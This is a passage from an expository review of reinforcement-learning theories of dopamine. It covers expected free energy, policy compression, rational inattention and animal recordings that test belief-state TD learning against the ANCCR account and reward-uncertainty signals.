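The entropy of final states is a poor measure of what an agent could learn, because it includes aleatoric uncertainty. Later versions of active inference deal with this by scoring policies by their expected free energy, G. Lower is better, so it is easier to read with the sign reversed:

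−G = expected ln C(o) + expected information gain

C(o) is now the prior probability of an outcome o, and it encodes the agent's preferences. Information gain is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs about hidden states after and before the outcome. An outcome that leaves those beliefs unchanged has an information gain of zero.

The table shows scores for a single press of each of three levers, where higher is better. Two are the levers from the start: an untried one, equally likely to give a reward on 80% or 20% of presses, and a familiar one that gives a reward on 60%. The third is known to give a reward on 50%.

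| Lever | Information gain | 2014 value, goal of 0.8 for reward | −G, goal of 0.8 | −G, goal of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.19 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −1.77 |
| Known to pay 50% | 0 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.97 |
| Known to pay 60% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −1.58 |

The 2014 formula can't distinguish the untried lever from the one known to pay half the time, but expected free energy can. It ranks the untried lever higher with the weaker goal and the familiar lever higher with the stronger goal.

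*Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* explains how the two formulas are related. Information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. That remaining entropy, called ambiguity, is 0.50 for the untried lever, because even a lever of known type pays unpredictably. Subtracting ambiguity from the 2014 value gives −G, so the later version no longer rewards aleatoric uncertainty. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls the part that the two versions share "risk".

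The agent can also gain information about the fixed rules of its environment. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simulated rat in an unfamiliar maze avoided places it had already visited and covered the space almost optimally. This behaviour disappeared when the modellers removed the information term. The result confirms that the term produces the exploration in the model, but a simulation can't show whether real rats compute it.

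### Does exploration follow from the free energy principle?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute a claim often made by supporters of the free energy principle, that exploration follows from the principle without a bonus added by hand. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, which stops an agent from reading too much into its observations. When they extended free energy to future observations in the way they considered most natural, the penalty remained and the agent avoided information. Expected free energy is this extended free energy minus the information gain, and the subtraction produces the drive to explore.

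Millidge and colleagues kept the drive to seek information but proposed deriving it from a different starting point, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. Their argument still removes one reason for preferring active inference to an uncertainty bonus. *Decision, Inference, and Information* more modestly describes the minimisation of expected free energy as a postulate about how agents decide, comparable to the assumption that they maximise expected utility. On that reading, the theory needs support from behavioural and neural evidence, as its rivals do.

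Active inference has had mixed results as a decision rule. In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) compared it with advanced versions of UCB and Thompson sampling on tasks with 10 to 80 options, one of which was better than the rest. The agents differed only in how they chose, not in how they learned. Active inference was inefficient in the long run when the best option stayed the same, but did substantially better than both alternatives when the best option changed from time to time. Because animals often face changing conditions, the second result makes the rule more plausible as a model of behaviour, though brains need not use the rule that performs best.

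### Entropy of actions and the cost of a complex policy

Entropy has a different role in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used machine-learning method in which the agent maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the entropy of its own actions. If the multiple is 1/β, the best policy is the softmax rule.

Suppose two actions lead to the same final state. A maximum-entropy agent prefers to mix them, while the agent in the 2014 model is indifferent, because mixing them doesn't change where it finishes. If a single action can lead to several final states, the 2014 agent values the spread of outcomes and the maximum-entropy agent doesn't. Neither the entropy of actions nor the entropy of outcomes measures how much the agent will learn. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) compares random exploration to a random walk and argues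 that an agent that seeks information covers an unknown environment much faster.

Policy compression adds a cost for fitting actions closely to circumstances. The cost, called policy complexity, is the mutual information between states and actions, meaning how much one could learn about the agent's situation by seeing what it does. An agent that always turns left has a complexity of zero. The best policy for an agent with limited capacity is

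P(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s, a))

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. If an animal turns left on 80% of all trials and meets a situation in which left and right are equally good, softmax predicts an even split, but policy compression predicts that it will turn left 80% of the time. Compression therefore produces habit as well as randomness. Lucy Lai and Gershman found signs of it in people. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, participants under time pressure used less complex policies and gave up reward as a result.

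Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, proposed that the brain enforces this limit by subtracting a policy cost from the prediction error:

δ = r − V − ln [P(a | s) / P(a)]

The idea was tested on existing recordings from five mice. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report which side it was on. The contrast of the pattern varied, and in each block correct reports of one side earned twice as much water as correct reports of the other. The mice came close to the highest reward possible for the complexity of their policies, with a median shortfall of 3.1%.

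After the outcome, dopamine neurons were more active when there was more water and less active when the chosen action had a higher value, as expected for a prediction error. They were also less active when the policy cost was higher, and leaving this cost out made the statistical model clearly worse.

Cost is hard to separate from the outcome in this task. Suppose a mouse turns right on half of all trials but on 95% of trials with a clear pattern on the right. On such a trial, a right turn has a cost of ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, and a mistaken left turn has a cost of −2.30. Correct choices therefore tend to have a higher cost and also earn water, and the correlation between cost and water was 0.53. Gershman and Lak included cost and water in their analysis, along with the average reward for each choice. But a mouse also has most reason to be confident in high-cost choices, so any confidence not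 captured by the average reward could look like an effect of cost. The precision theory also predicts a smaller response to reward after a confident choice, because precision has already risen. A better test would change how often each action was correct while keeping the expected reward on a given trial the same.

### Tonic dopamine and the price of attention

Precision can also refer to how accurately an agent stores what it learns. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (Mikhael, Lai and Gershman, 2021) combines two earlier ideas, that tonic dopamine signals the average reward available in a situation and that it controls precision. The paper connects them on the grounds that attention takes effort, so an agent should seek more precise information only when the available reward is large enough to justify it.

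In their model, an agent estimates a quantity such as the size of a reward by combining a noisy observation with a prior belief based on the context. If the prior has precision p₀, R is the reward incentive and c is the cost of information, the best precision for the observation is

p = max(0, 2R/c − p₀)

Suppose c and p₀ are both 1, and an agent learns about rewards of 4 and 8 in a context where the average is 6. With R = 1, p is 1, so the agent gives the observation and the context equal weight, and its estimates average 5 and 7. With R = 2, p rises to 3 and the estimates become 4.5 and 7.5. If tonic dopamine signals R, more dopamine makes the two rewards easier to tell apart, so the agent chooses the better one more consistently and explores less.

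Mikhael and colleagues distinguish the actual precision of information from the precision the agent assumes when using it. Dopamine during learning sets the actual precision, and dopamine at the time of choice sets the assumed precision. The two normally match because a context has the same average reward during learning and choice. A drug given only before the choice would make the agent overestimate the precision of its memories. The model also predicts that plentiful rewards raise precision only if attention can help to obtain them. Rewards that come regardless of what the animal does should lower it.

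The account usually makes the same predictions as the gain theory, but Mikhael and colleagues designed an experiment that would separate them. Suppose an animal learns about rewards of 2 and 6 in one setting and 6 and 10 in another, and then chooses between the two options worth 6. The context lowers the estimate in the poorer setting and raises it in the richer one. If observation and context have equal weight, the estimates are 5 and 7, and with β = 0.5 the animal picks the option from the richer setting 73% of the time. Raising dopamine at the moment of choice would increase this preference to 88% if dopamine is a gain and β doubles, but reduce it to 62% if dopamine raises the assumed precision from 1 to 3, because the estimates would move to 5.5 and 6.5. The predicted reduction might explain why some studies find more exploration when dopamine is high, though Mikhael and colleagues had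 only simulated the experiment.

### What each theory predicts when dopamine changes

The table below shows the predicted effects of changing dopamine only at the time of choice, which leaves what the agent has already learned unchanged. The last column gives the effect on the indifference point between a familiar option and an uncertain one. The row for gain follows the model of Humphries and colleagues; Gilbertson and Steele's model predicts an effect in the opposite direction. Gain and precision are almost impossible to tell apart in simple choices. Ambiguous evidence is a better test, because only the precision theory predicts that more dopamine will make an agent interpret it optimistically. Brain imaging is another, because the precision theory also predicts when confidence should rise.

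| Theory | Dopamine rises | Dopamine falls | Point of indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | The agent chooses new or uncertain options more often | It chooses them less often | Moves |
| Gain | Choices follow estimated values more closely | Choices become more random | Stays the same |
| Precision | Choices follow the values of policies more closely, including any value placed on information; the agent becomes more optimistic | Choices become more random and optimism fades, but learning continues | Stays the same, unless optimism changes what the agent believes about the options |
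| Rational inattention | Estimates depend less on context, so the agent chooses the larger reward more consistently | Estimates move towards the average for the context, and choices become more random | Moves if context has biased the estimates |

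## Recordings from animals: do dopamine signals reflect beliefs about hidden states?

Belief-state theory predicts that two animals that see and smell the same things will have different dopamine responses if they have reached different conclusions about the hidden state. Experimenters can test this without manipulating dopamine, but they need a task in which the cues stay the same while the most probable hidden state changes.

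### Confidence in a perceptual decision

A state can be hidden because the evidence for it is faint. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that watched a cloud of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. The monkeys reported the shared direction with an eye movement and got a reward if they were right.

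An ordinary TD learner would keep one value for each strength of motion. If the monkey is right 70% of the time at some strength, that value is 0.7 of a reward on every such trial, even when the monkey is about to make a mistake. A learner with a belief state instead estimates its chance of being right on the current trial. This estimate, called decision confidence, depends on how strong the motion looked, which varies because perception is noisy.

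Suppose the animal perceives the true motion plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses according to the sign of the sum. The table lists the average perceived strength, ignoring direction.

| True strength | Perceived strength, correct choices | Perceived strength, errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Stronger motion makes the animal more confident before correct choices but less confident before errors, because strong motion leads to an error only when noise pushes the percept just past zero.

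The dopamine responses fitted the belief-state model. As Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024) explain in *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*, dopamine neurons fired more during stronger motion. At any given motion strength, they fired less before errors than before correct choices, and this difference appeared before the eyes moved. Responses to the reward were smaller after easier decisions, as expected of a prediction error. When Lak and colleagues varied the reward size, the responses depended on that too, although some neurons were more sensitive to size and others to uncertainty.

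These results rule out a learner with one value for each display, but not one that attaches values directly to percepts. A monkey could learn from experience that reward usually follows when motion looks strong, without representing a probability. The confidence pattern is also less general than the table suggests. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found that signals in mice differed between correct choices and errors before the outcome, but it cites evidence that confidence does not always have this relationship to the strength of the stimulus.

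### Waiting for a reward that may not come

In the timing experiment by Starkweather and colleagues, dopamine responses were smaller for later rewards when every trial had a reward, but larger for later rewards when one trial in ten had none. A simpler explanation for the increase is that animals judge long intervals less precisely, so a late reward might be more surprising merely because the mouse had lost track of time.

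Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) repeated both tasks, with four mice in each, and checked this. The mice learned one odour whose reward came after a variable delay and another whose reward always came after 2.8 seconds. Poor timing should affect both odours equally, but in the task with omissions, a reward at 2.8 seconds evoked a larger response after the variable-delay odour than after the fixed-delay one. Of the 41 dopamine neurons recorded in this task, 29 responded more to later rewards.

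Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex flattened this upward trend on average, and 24 of 47 neurons responded less to later rewards. The clear downward trend seen in the other task did not appear, perhaps because the researchers silenced the cortex on only one side. The mice still expected rewards, since the neurons' responses were only about 55% as large as those to an unexpected reward. In the task without omissions, silencing the cortex made no difference.

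### Rewards between two familiar sizes

Babayan and colleagues used a stricter test, a two-state task in which belief-state theory predicts that a larger reward will sometimes evoke a smaller dopamine response. They trained 11 mice on blocks of five trials in which the same odour always preceded sugar water, with 1 microlitre per trial in some blocks and 10 in others. A tone marked the start of each block but did not indicate the reward size. Each mouse completed about 4,000 trials with each of these two sizes and about 42 with each of four rare sizes (2, 4, 6 and 8 microlitres).

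The researchers used an optical fibre to measure calcium, which rises when neurons fire. In seven mice the fibre was above the dopamine neurons' cell bodies, and in four it was at their endings in the ventral striatum. Both placements gave the same pattern.

On the first trial of a block, the response rose with the reward in a nearly straight line, so it differed between the rare and familiar sizes. On the second trial, it followed a curve that rose, fell and rose again, as the belief-state model predicts. (A sentence in the paper reporting smaller responses to 2 and 4 microlitres than to 6 and 8 appears to be a slip, because it conflicts with the model that fitted the data best.) The mice's anticipatory licking changed in the same way. Between the second and third trials, it increased after the smaller rare rewards and decreased after the larger ones.

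Babayan and colleagues compared six models, including ordinary TD learners whose expectations at the start of a block depended on the block before. Only the models with beliefs reproduced the curve. The best belief model's values also matched anticipatory licking better than the values from ordinary TD learning did, although the models had been fitted only to dopamine. Neither type of model fitted the dopamine response to the odour significantly better than the other.

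The experiment is good evidence that mice treated the blocks as two distinct situations, but weaker evidence that they held graded probabilities. Averaged recordings cannot distinguish a mouse that was 80% sure of the small state on every trial from one that was certain of the small state on 80% of trials and certain of the large state on the rest, because value in this model is a weighted sum of beliefs and both mice would have the same average error.

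### Choosing between two ports

*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory in mice that had to choose where to seek a reward, rather than just wait for one as in the odour experiments. Five mice poked their noses into a left or a right port. One port gave water on 75% of visits and the other never did. The ports swapped roles without warning after the mouse had earned between 7 and 23 rewards. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens.

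With Bayesian inference, a mouse should expect the same reward after one reward as after several. Since the wrong port never gives a reward, a single reward proves that the mouse has chosen the right one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a swap before the next trial. The mouse should then be 95% sure of its port and expect a reward of 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71. Another reward would produce a prediction error of 0.29. An ordinary learner whose expectation starts at 0, with the learning rate that best fitted these mice (0.85), would expect 0.98 after two rewards, so a third would produce an error of only 0.02.

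Failure is more ambiguous. One unrewarded visit lowers the Bayesian mouse's belief that it had the right port from 95% to 83%, and a second lowers it to about 49%. The Bayesian mouse should therefore stay after one failure but switch after about two, which is roughly how quickly the real mice found the new port.

The researchers compared eight models. The table shows how much six of them improved on a simple learner with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. Higher values are better, but they can't be compared across columns because each column uses a different statistical measure.

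| Model | Fit to choices | Fit to dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian beliefs, fixed values | 537 | 119 |
| Bayesian beliefs, learned values | 531 | 81 |
| Updates the unchosen port in the opposite direction | 362 | −19 |
| Forgets the value of the unchosen port | 646 | 19 |
| Learning rate grows with recent errors (Pearce–Hall) | 656 | 20 |
| Learning rate adapts to unexpected outcomes | 678 | 23 |

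The mice's choices alone gave no reason to prefer the Bayesian models, since the last three models did only slightly better and the difference was not significant. The dopamine responses clearly supported the Bayesian models. As the mice collected rewards, the dopamine response to the next reward fell and then levelled off above zero. If the previous trial had been rewarded, the response hardly depended on earlier trials.

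When mice switched ports, a reward also evoked more dopamine if they had recently earned more at the port they had just left. Updating only the chosen port's value does not explain this, but inference does, because a reward at one port is evidence against the other. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* also found that inferred states strongly influenced accumbens dopamine in a two-armed bandit. In Qü and colleagues' data, only 94 of 30,707 trials could begin the most revealing sequence, a reward at one port followed directly by a reward at the other.

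### Dopamine that ramps up before a reward

Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward. Ordinary TD learning does not explain these ramps, because if the animal knows the route, each step brings exactly the progress it expected and the prediction error should be zero. Some researchers took the ramps to mean that dopamine signals value itself, as a form of motivation.

Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, argue that dopamine ramps are prediction errors caused by uncertainty about position. Suppose a mouse is running towards a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. The value is 0.656 four steps away and 0.729 three steps away. From four steps away, the mouse thinks its next move is equally likely to leave it one step or five steps from the reward. The average value of those two positions is 0.745, which is more than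 0.729 because value rises more steeply near the reward. The prediction error is then 0.9 × 0.745 − 0.656, or about +0.015.

When the mouse arrives, it can see where it is, which corrects the overestimate. But the overestimate and correction recur at the next step, so a learner whose values remain accurate must keep getting small positive errors. In the example, each error is about 2% of the current value, so the errors grow as the value rises, from 0.006 at twelve steps from the reward to 0.015 at four.

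If feedback causes the dopamine ramp, dimming the scene should change the ramp's shape. Mikhael and colleagues predicted that dopamine would rise and then fall when feedback deteriorated as the animal approached a reward, and they observed this in mice navigating a virtual environment of varying brightness. A pure value signal should have kept rising as the mice neared the reward.

Uncertainty about position may not fully explain the ramps. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps appeared in mice only when the pause between trials was short compared with the trial. The sensory-feedback model doesn't obviously explain this, since a longer pause doesn't make the mouse less sure of its position during the approach. The experiment came from the group behind a rival theory, which had predicted that the timescale would matter.

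### The rival: dopamine as a signal to look for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn by looking back after a reward at what came before it. In a world with many cues and few rewards, this would be less demanding than making a prediction at every cue and waiting to see whether it comes true. The theory is called adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor").

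The stored quantity is P(cue ← reward), the fraction of rewards that the cue preceded. Bayes' rule converts it into a prediction:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The last two terms stand for how often rewards and cues occur. The table applies the formula to four situations.

| Situation | P(cue ← reward) | P(reward) / P(cue) | P(cue → reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cue brings a reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
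| One cue in ten brings a reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rewards stop | 1 (not updated) | 0 | 0 |
| Every cue brings a reward, and as many rewards come without a cue | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The full model also subtracts the association expected by chance, since a very common cue precedes most rewards without causing them. It then combines the backward and forward measures into a net contingency and adjusts this for other causes that already explain the reward, and dopamine signals the result. If the signal for an event is large enough, the animal treats the event as a "meaningful causal target", meaning one whose own causes are worth learning. Rewards are innately such targets, and a cue can become one by causing rewards.

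This signal looks just like a prediction error in many classic experiments. It reproduces blocking and the effects of reward size and probability in the model's simulations. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for situations where the theories' predictions differ, and measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice. The table covers most of their 11 tests.

| Experiment | TD prediction | Result |
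|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice get sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average | Response to the drops shrinks slightly with experience | Response grew |
| A drop comes after an unusually long gap | Smaller response | Larger response |
| The delay between cue and reward changes permanently from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the cue, and a dip at 3 seconds | No significant change, and no dip |
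| Rewards stop | Response to the cue disappears along with licking | Response outlasted licking |
| A second cue comes before the first cue's reward has arrived | Negative response | Positive but smaller response |
| Two cues in sequence precede a reward | Response grows first at the later cue | Both responses grew together |
| Light suppresses dopamine neurons from the later cue until the reward | No learning about the earlier cue | Every mouse learned |

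The TD predictions in the table depend on what the modeller includes in the state. Jeong and colleagues used conventional versions, in which time steps follow each cue, and they concede that they cannot rule out every alternative. They see this flexibility as a weakness of TD learning, because a theory that can adopt any state representation is hard to refute. The flexibility also means that several of the results are stronger evidence against the classic time steps than against prediction errors. Starkweather and Uchida had already pointed out that belief-state models do not require the dopamine response to shift gradually from reward back to cue, because an animal can learn that a cue predicts a reward separately from learning when the reward will arrive. Joe Paton's group found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data from these tests.

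The growing response to random drops is harder for any version of the theory to explain. A reward should be most surprising when the animal does not expect it at all, so learning to expect drops should not increase the response. One possible explanation is that the mice were still learning how good the sugar water was. Jeong and colleagues reject this because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. The licking shows that the mice wanted the sugar water, but not that they already valued it as much as they ever would.

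### Extra rewards with and without a warning

The last row of the table of probabilities suggests a direct test. When unannounced rewards are added, every cue is still followed by a reward, but the cue now precedes a smaller share of all rewards. ANCCR therefore predicts a weaker dopamine response to the cue, while a TD model that covers only the time between cue and reward predicts no change. Jeong and colleagues found that the response weakened, and did so faster than when rewards stopped altogether.

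In *The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior* (2025), Lechen Qian, Mark Burrell and colleagues added a condition that distinguishes ANCCR from a better TD model. Some mice got the extra rewards without warning, while others got them after a different odour. In both groups, the original odour preceded a smaller share of the rewards, so ANCCR predicts a weaker response to it. But anticipatory licking and the dopamine response to the original odour fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

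A TD model can explain this if it treats the time between trials as a state with its own value. The error when an odour appears is the odour's value minus the value of waiting. Suppose the odour is worth 0.8 and discounting is steep, so only rewards in the next few seconds matter much. If waiting is worth nothing, the error is 0.8. If free rewards might arrive at any moment and make waiting worth 0.3, the error drops to 0.5, even though the odour predicts reward just as well. When a second odour announces the extra rewards, a mouse that smells nothing can infer that no reward is imminent. Waiting is then worth little, and the error stays near 0.8.

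A commentary on the experiment, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the responses follow prediction errors computed from belief states and support TD learning over recent alternatives. Qian and colleagues also showed that recurrent networks trained with TD errors developed a similar representation of the time between trials. This partly answers the complaint about flexibility, because nobody designed the networks' states to fit the result.

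Namboodiri's group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They argue that mice treat two odours that precede the same reward as partly equivalent. On this account, when a second odour precedes the extra rewards, every reward still follows one of the two odours, and this shared association protects what the mice learned about the original odour. Free rewards weaken both the specific association and the shared one. They cite as evidence that Qian's mice learned about the second odour unusually fast.

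This process is plausible and has a long history in psychology, but ANCCR did not include it before Qian's result. In the group's own experiments the protection was temporary, as mice eventually stopped responding to an unrewarded tone while continuing to respond to a rewarded one. A longer experiment could therefore distinguish generalisation from the TD explanation. If generalisation protected the original odour, its dopamine response should eventually fall when announced extra rewards continue for long enough, whereas it should stay high if the TD explanation is right.

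### Can a reward erase a memory?

The reply also reports new experiments that are a bigger problem for hidden-state theories. When a cue stops bringing rewards, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn quickly if the rewards return. A hidden-state theory can explain this if the animal infers that it is in a new situation, where the cue no longer brings rewards, and keeps the cue's old value for when the old situation returns. In ANCCR, the memory survives because P(cue ← reward) changes only when a reward arrives, so erasing it requires giving the animal rewards without the cue.

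Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without rewards. Another group heard A without rewards, mixed with B, which was still rewarded. The researchers later stopped the rewards for B too, then restored the rewards for both tones. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group was as slow as when it first learned A, and 40% of its mice never relearned it.

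One hidden-state model could reproduce this difference, because hearing rewarded B trials might persuade the mouse that it was still in the original situation, so that it overwrote A's old value. The researchers therefore gave a third group five daily sessions of A without rewards and, later, sessions of B with rewards. The value of A should have been safely stored by the time the B sessions began, but these mice also relearned A slowly.

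Suppressing dopamine neurons when the B rewards arrived protected the memory of A, as ANCCR predicts. These results are the best evidence for the theory so far. The hidden-state models that the researchers tested could not explain all of them, and the recurrent network that Qian and colleagues favoured did not even reproduce the difference between the first two groups. A richer model might do better, for example if the mouse could conclude from the B sessions that A and B no longer go together, and so take longer to trust A again. So far the evidence is split, because TD learning with beliefs accounts more naturally for the response to announced rewards, and ANCCR for the effect of rewards on old memories.

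### Using beliefs and training them

Even if dopamine errors depend on beliefs, the recordings do not show that dopamine updates those beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief using the reward itself as evidence, without calculating a prediction error.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, separated the two roles in mice. In each trial, the mouse first chose between two ports, and this choice usually determined which of two further ports it could visit for a possible reward. From time to time, the better of these further ports changed. Dopamine responses followed prediction errors based on values that the mice had inferred from the structure of the task, and also reflected the recent reward rate and the mice's movements. Rewards strongly affected the next choice, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons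 at the outcome did not.

They reproduced the pattern in a model with two parts. A network representing the cortex learned to predict what the mouse would observe next, and so learned to track the hidden state. A second part, representing the basal ganglia, used dopamine prediction errors to learn the value of each action in each state. Once the model has learned the task, a reward changes its choice by revising its belief about which port is good. An artificial burst of dopamine changes only the stored values, because it carries no evidence about the ports, and the change from one trial is too small to affect the choice.

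The bandit experiment supports the same conclusion. When Qü and colleagues fitted a model in which the values attached to the belief states could change with experience, the best-fitting learning rate for most mice was zero. A model that never used the prediction error explained the choices just as well, even though dopamine closely followed that error.

Dopamine does affect choices in tasks where animals keep adjusting values. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (Lak, Okun and colleagues, 2020), mice combined faint visual evidence with what they had learned about the rewards for each side. Before the outcome, activity in both dopamine neurons and the medial prefrontal cortex reflected the product of confidence and learned value. Liebana and colleagues report that changing dopamine before the outcome did not alter the current decision,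 but changing it after the outcome shifted later ones. Confidence matters for this learning, they explain, because a reward after a difficult decision produces a larger prediction error than a reward after an easy one, so it should create a stronger bias towards repeating the choice. Experiments in several species have found this bias, mainly when the next decision is also difficult.

The recordings therefore support the conclusion that beliefs feed into the prediction error. They provide little evidence that accumbens dopamine represents the beliefs themselves, and the effects of silencing the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus suggest that the beliefs are computed elsewhere. We don't yet know whether dopamine helps animals learn to make these inferences, because nearly all of the animals had practised for days or weeks before the recordings began. Qü's mice, for example, first spent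 about ten days on easier versions of the task. The networks of Lee and colleagues could make fast inferences only after slow training by TD errors, and after that they no longer needed those errors to change their connections. If brains work the same way, interfering with dopamine at the outcome should have little effect on a trained animal's next choice, as Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found, but should prevent an untrained animal from learning to make fast inferences.

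## Recordings from animals: do dopamine signals carry uncertainty about reward?

Dopamine signals can reflect beliefs about hidden states without carrying a separate signal of uncertainty. A separate signal would have to vary with uncertainty even when the expected reward and the prediction error stay the same.

### A ramp before uncertain rewards

In 2003, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz reported what looked like such a signal. They taught two monkeys that five pictures predicted a drop of juice with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, respectively. The picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, and any juice came as it disappeared. The dopamine neurons' burst of firing at the picture grew with the probability of juice, and their burst at the juice shrank with it, as expected of prediction errors. But many neurons also fired increasingly fast between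 the picture's appearance and the time the juice was due. This ramp was largest at 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0% and 100%. In one set of recordings at 50%, average firing rose from 2.5 impulses a second before the picture to 3.9 in the last half second before the juice was due.

A follow-up experiment varied the amount of juice. Each picture was followed by one of two equally likely amounts: small or medium, small or large, or medium or large. The ramp was largest for the small-or-large picture, which had the widest gap between amounts, even though the medium-or-large picture had the highest average. Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008), in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, therefore describe the ramp as a signal of risk, the economists' term for the spread of outcomes whose probabilities are known. The same neurons also produced ordinary prediction-error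 bursts, but the sizes of the two responses were unrelated.

The 2003 paper suggested that this extra dopamine might help explain why people enjoy gambling. Niv and colleagues objected that the ramp comes too late to influence the choice to gamble. In TD learning, an animal chooses between options by the values it assigns them when they appear, and the dopamine burst when the picture appeared did not reflect the ramp that followed. The animal would therefore value an uncertain option the same as a certain one with the same average reward.

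### How averaging can imitate uncertainty

Niv and colleagues also showed how the ramp could arise without any code for uncertainty. Suppose juice worth 1 comes with probability p, and the monkey has learned to expect p. The prediction error is then 1 − p on the fraction p of trials with juice and −p on the rest, so the errors average to zero.

Firing rates do not average to zero, because dopamine neurons start from only two to four impulses a second. In the monkeys, firing rose by up to 270% for positive errors but fell by only about 55% for negative ones. If negative errors shrink to a sixth of their true size, the average becomes

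p(1 − p) − (1/6)p(1 − p) = (5/6)p(1 − p)

The average signal is 0.21 when the probability of reward, p, is 50%, 0.16 when it is 25% or 75%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The average is proportional to p(1 − p), which is the variance of the reward, so it tracks uncertainty even though each neuron signals only prediction errors.

The calculation explains the extra activity when the juice is due, but not the rise beforehand. To explain the rise, Niv and colleagues used the classic model's separate value for each time step. Suppose every step has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. A drop of juice produces an error of +0.5, which raises the value of the last step to 0.6. On the next trial, reaching that step is better than expected, so an error of +0.1 occurs one step before the juice. On the trial after that, an error of +0.02 occurs another step earlier. When the juice is missing,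 negative errors of the same sizes move back in the same way, but the low baseline compresses them. The table gives the average activity these errors produce when juice and no juice are equally likely, ignoring errors left over from earlier trials.

| Learning rate | Two steps before the juice is due | One step before | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

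A faster learner thus produces a broader ramp with the same peak. Niv and colleagues used this to explain why the ramp was small or missing when the picture disappeared well before the juice was due. Animals learn slowly under those conditions, so only a little of each error should pass back to earlier moments in the trial. If the ramp signalled uncertainty, it should have been at least as large with the gap as without it, because the monkey also had to judge when the juice would come.

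Under this explanation, an animal that learned from the compressed errors would overestimate uncertain rewards, so something outside the dopamine neurons has to correct for the compression. Niv and colleagues suggested that connections might weaken more readily than they strengthen, or that another chemical, perhaps serotonin, might carry the negative errors.

### What happens on single trials

If averaging creates the ramp, no single trial should contain one. In *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2005) replied that individual trials appeared to show sustained rises in firing. They admitted that this was hard to judge in neurons that fire so rarely, because almost any impulse could count as a positive error and any pause as a negative one.

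Their test of the previous outcome is more convincing. If the averaging account is right, neurons should fire more late in the delay when the same picture brought juice last time. With a learning rate of 0.8, the signal one step before the juice would be +0.40 if the previous trial was rewarded and about −0.07 if it was not. Of the 54 neurons they tested at even odds, 51 showed no significant difference, nor did the group as a whole. A lower learning rate would make the difference harder to detect, but it would also remove most of the ramp.

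Fiorillo and colleagues based another argument on the pictures that promised two possible amounts of juice. The ramp grew with the gap between the amounts, but the burst at the juice was the same size for all three pictures, an example of the flat responses that Gershman later modelled. If the ramp consisted of echoes of the errors at the juice, as the averaging account holds, it should also have been the same size for all three. This counts against that account unless the brain learns from errors before scaling them.

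Later recordings confirm that dopamine can ramp within a trial, but they do not tie ramps to uncertain rewards. Niv and colleagues proposed a test that would average many neurons within one trial, and a fluorescent sensor comes close to this by pooling release from many nerve endings. The mouse ramps in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* required both short pauses between trials and a tone that changed as the sugar water approached. A steady tone, which is more like the monkeys' unchanging picture, produced no ramp.

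*Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* varied the probability of reward directly. Lowering the probability of a food pellet from 100% to 50% increased the dopamine response to the pellet but did not change the sustained release before it. The sustained release appeared when the animals had to press a lever after the cue, but not when they had to press it before the cue, so it seemed to reflect an upcoming action. The rodent studies measured dopamine release in the accumbens, whereas the original study recorded neuron firing in monkeys, and release does not simply follow firing. The ramp in firing seen in monkeys may therefore be real without producing an uncertainty signal in the accumbens.

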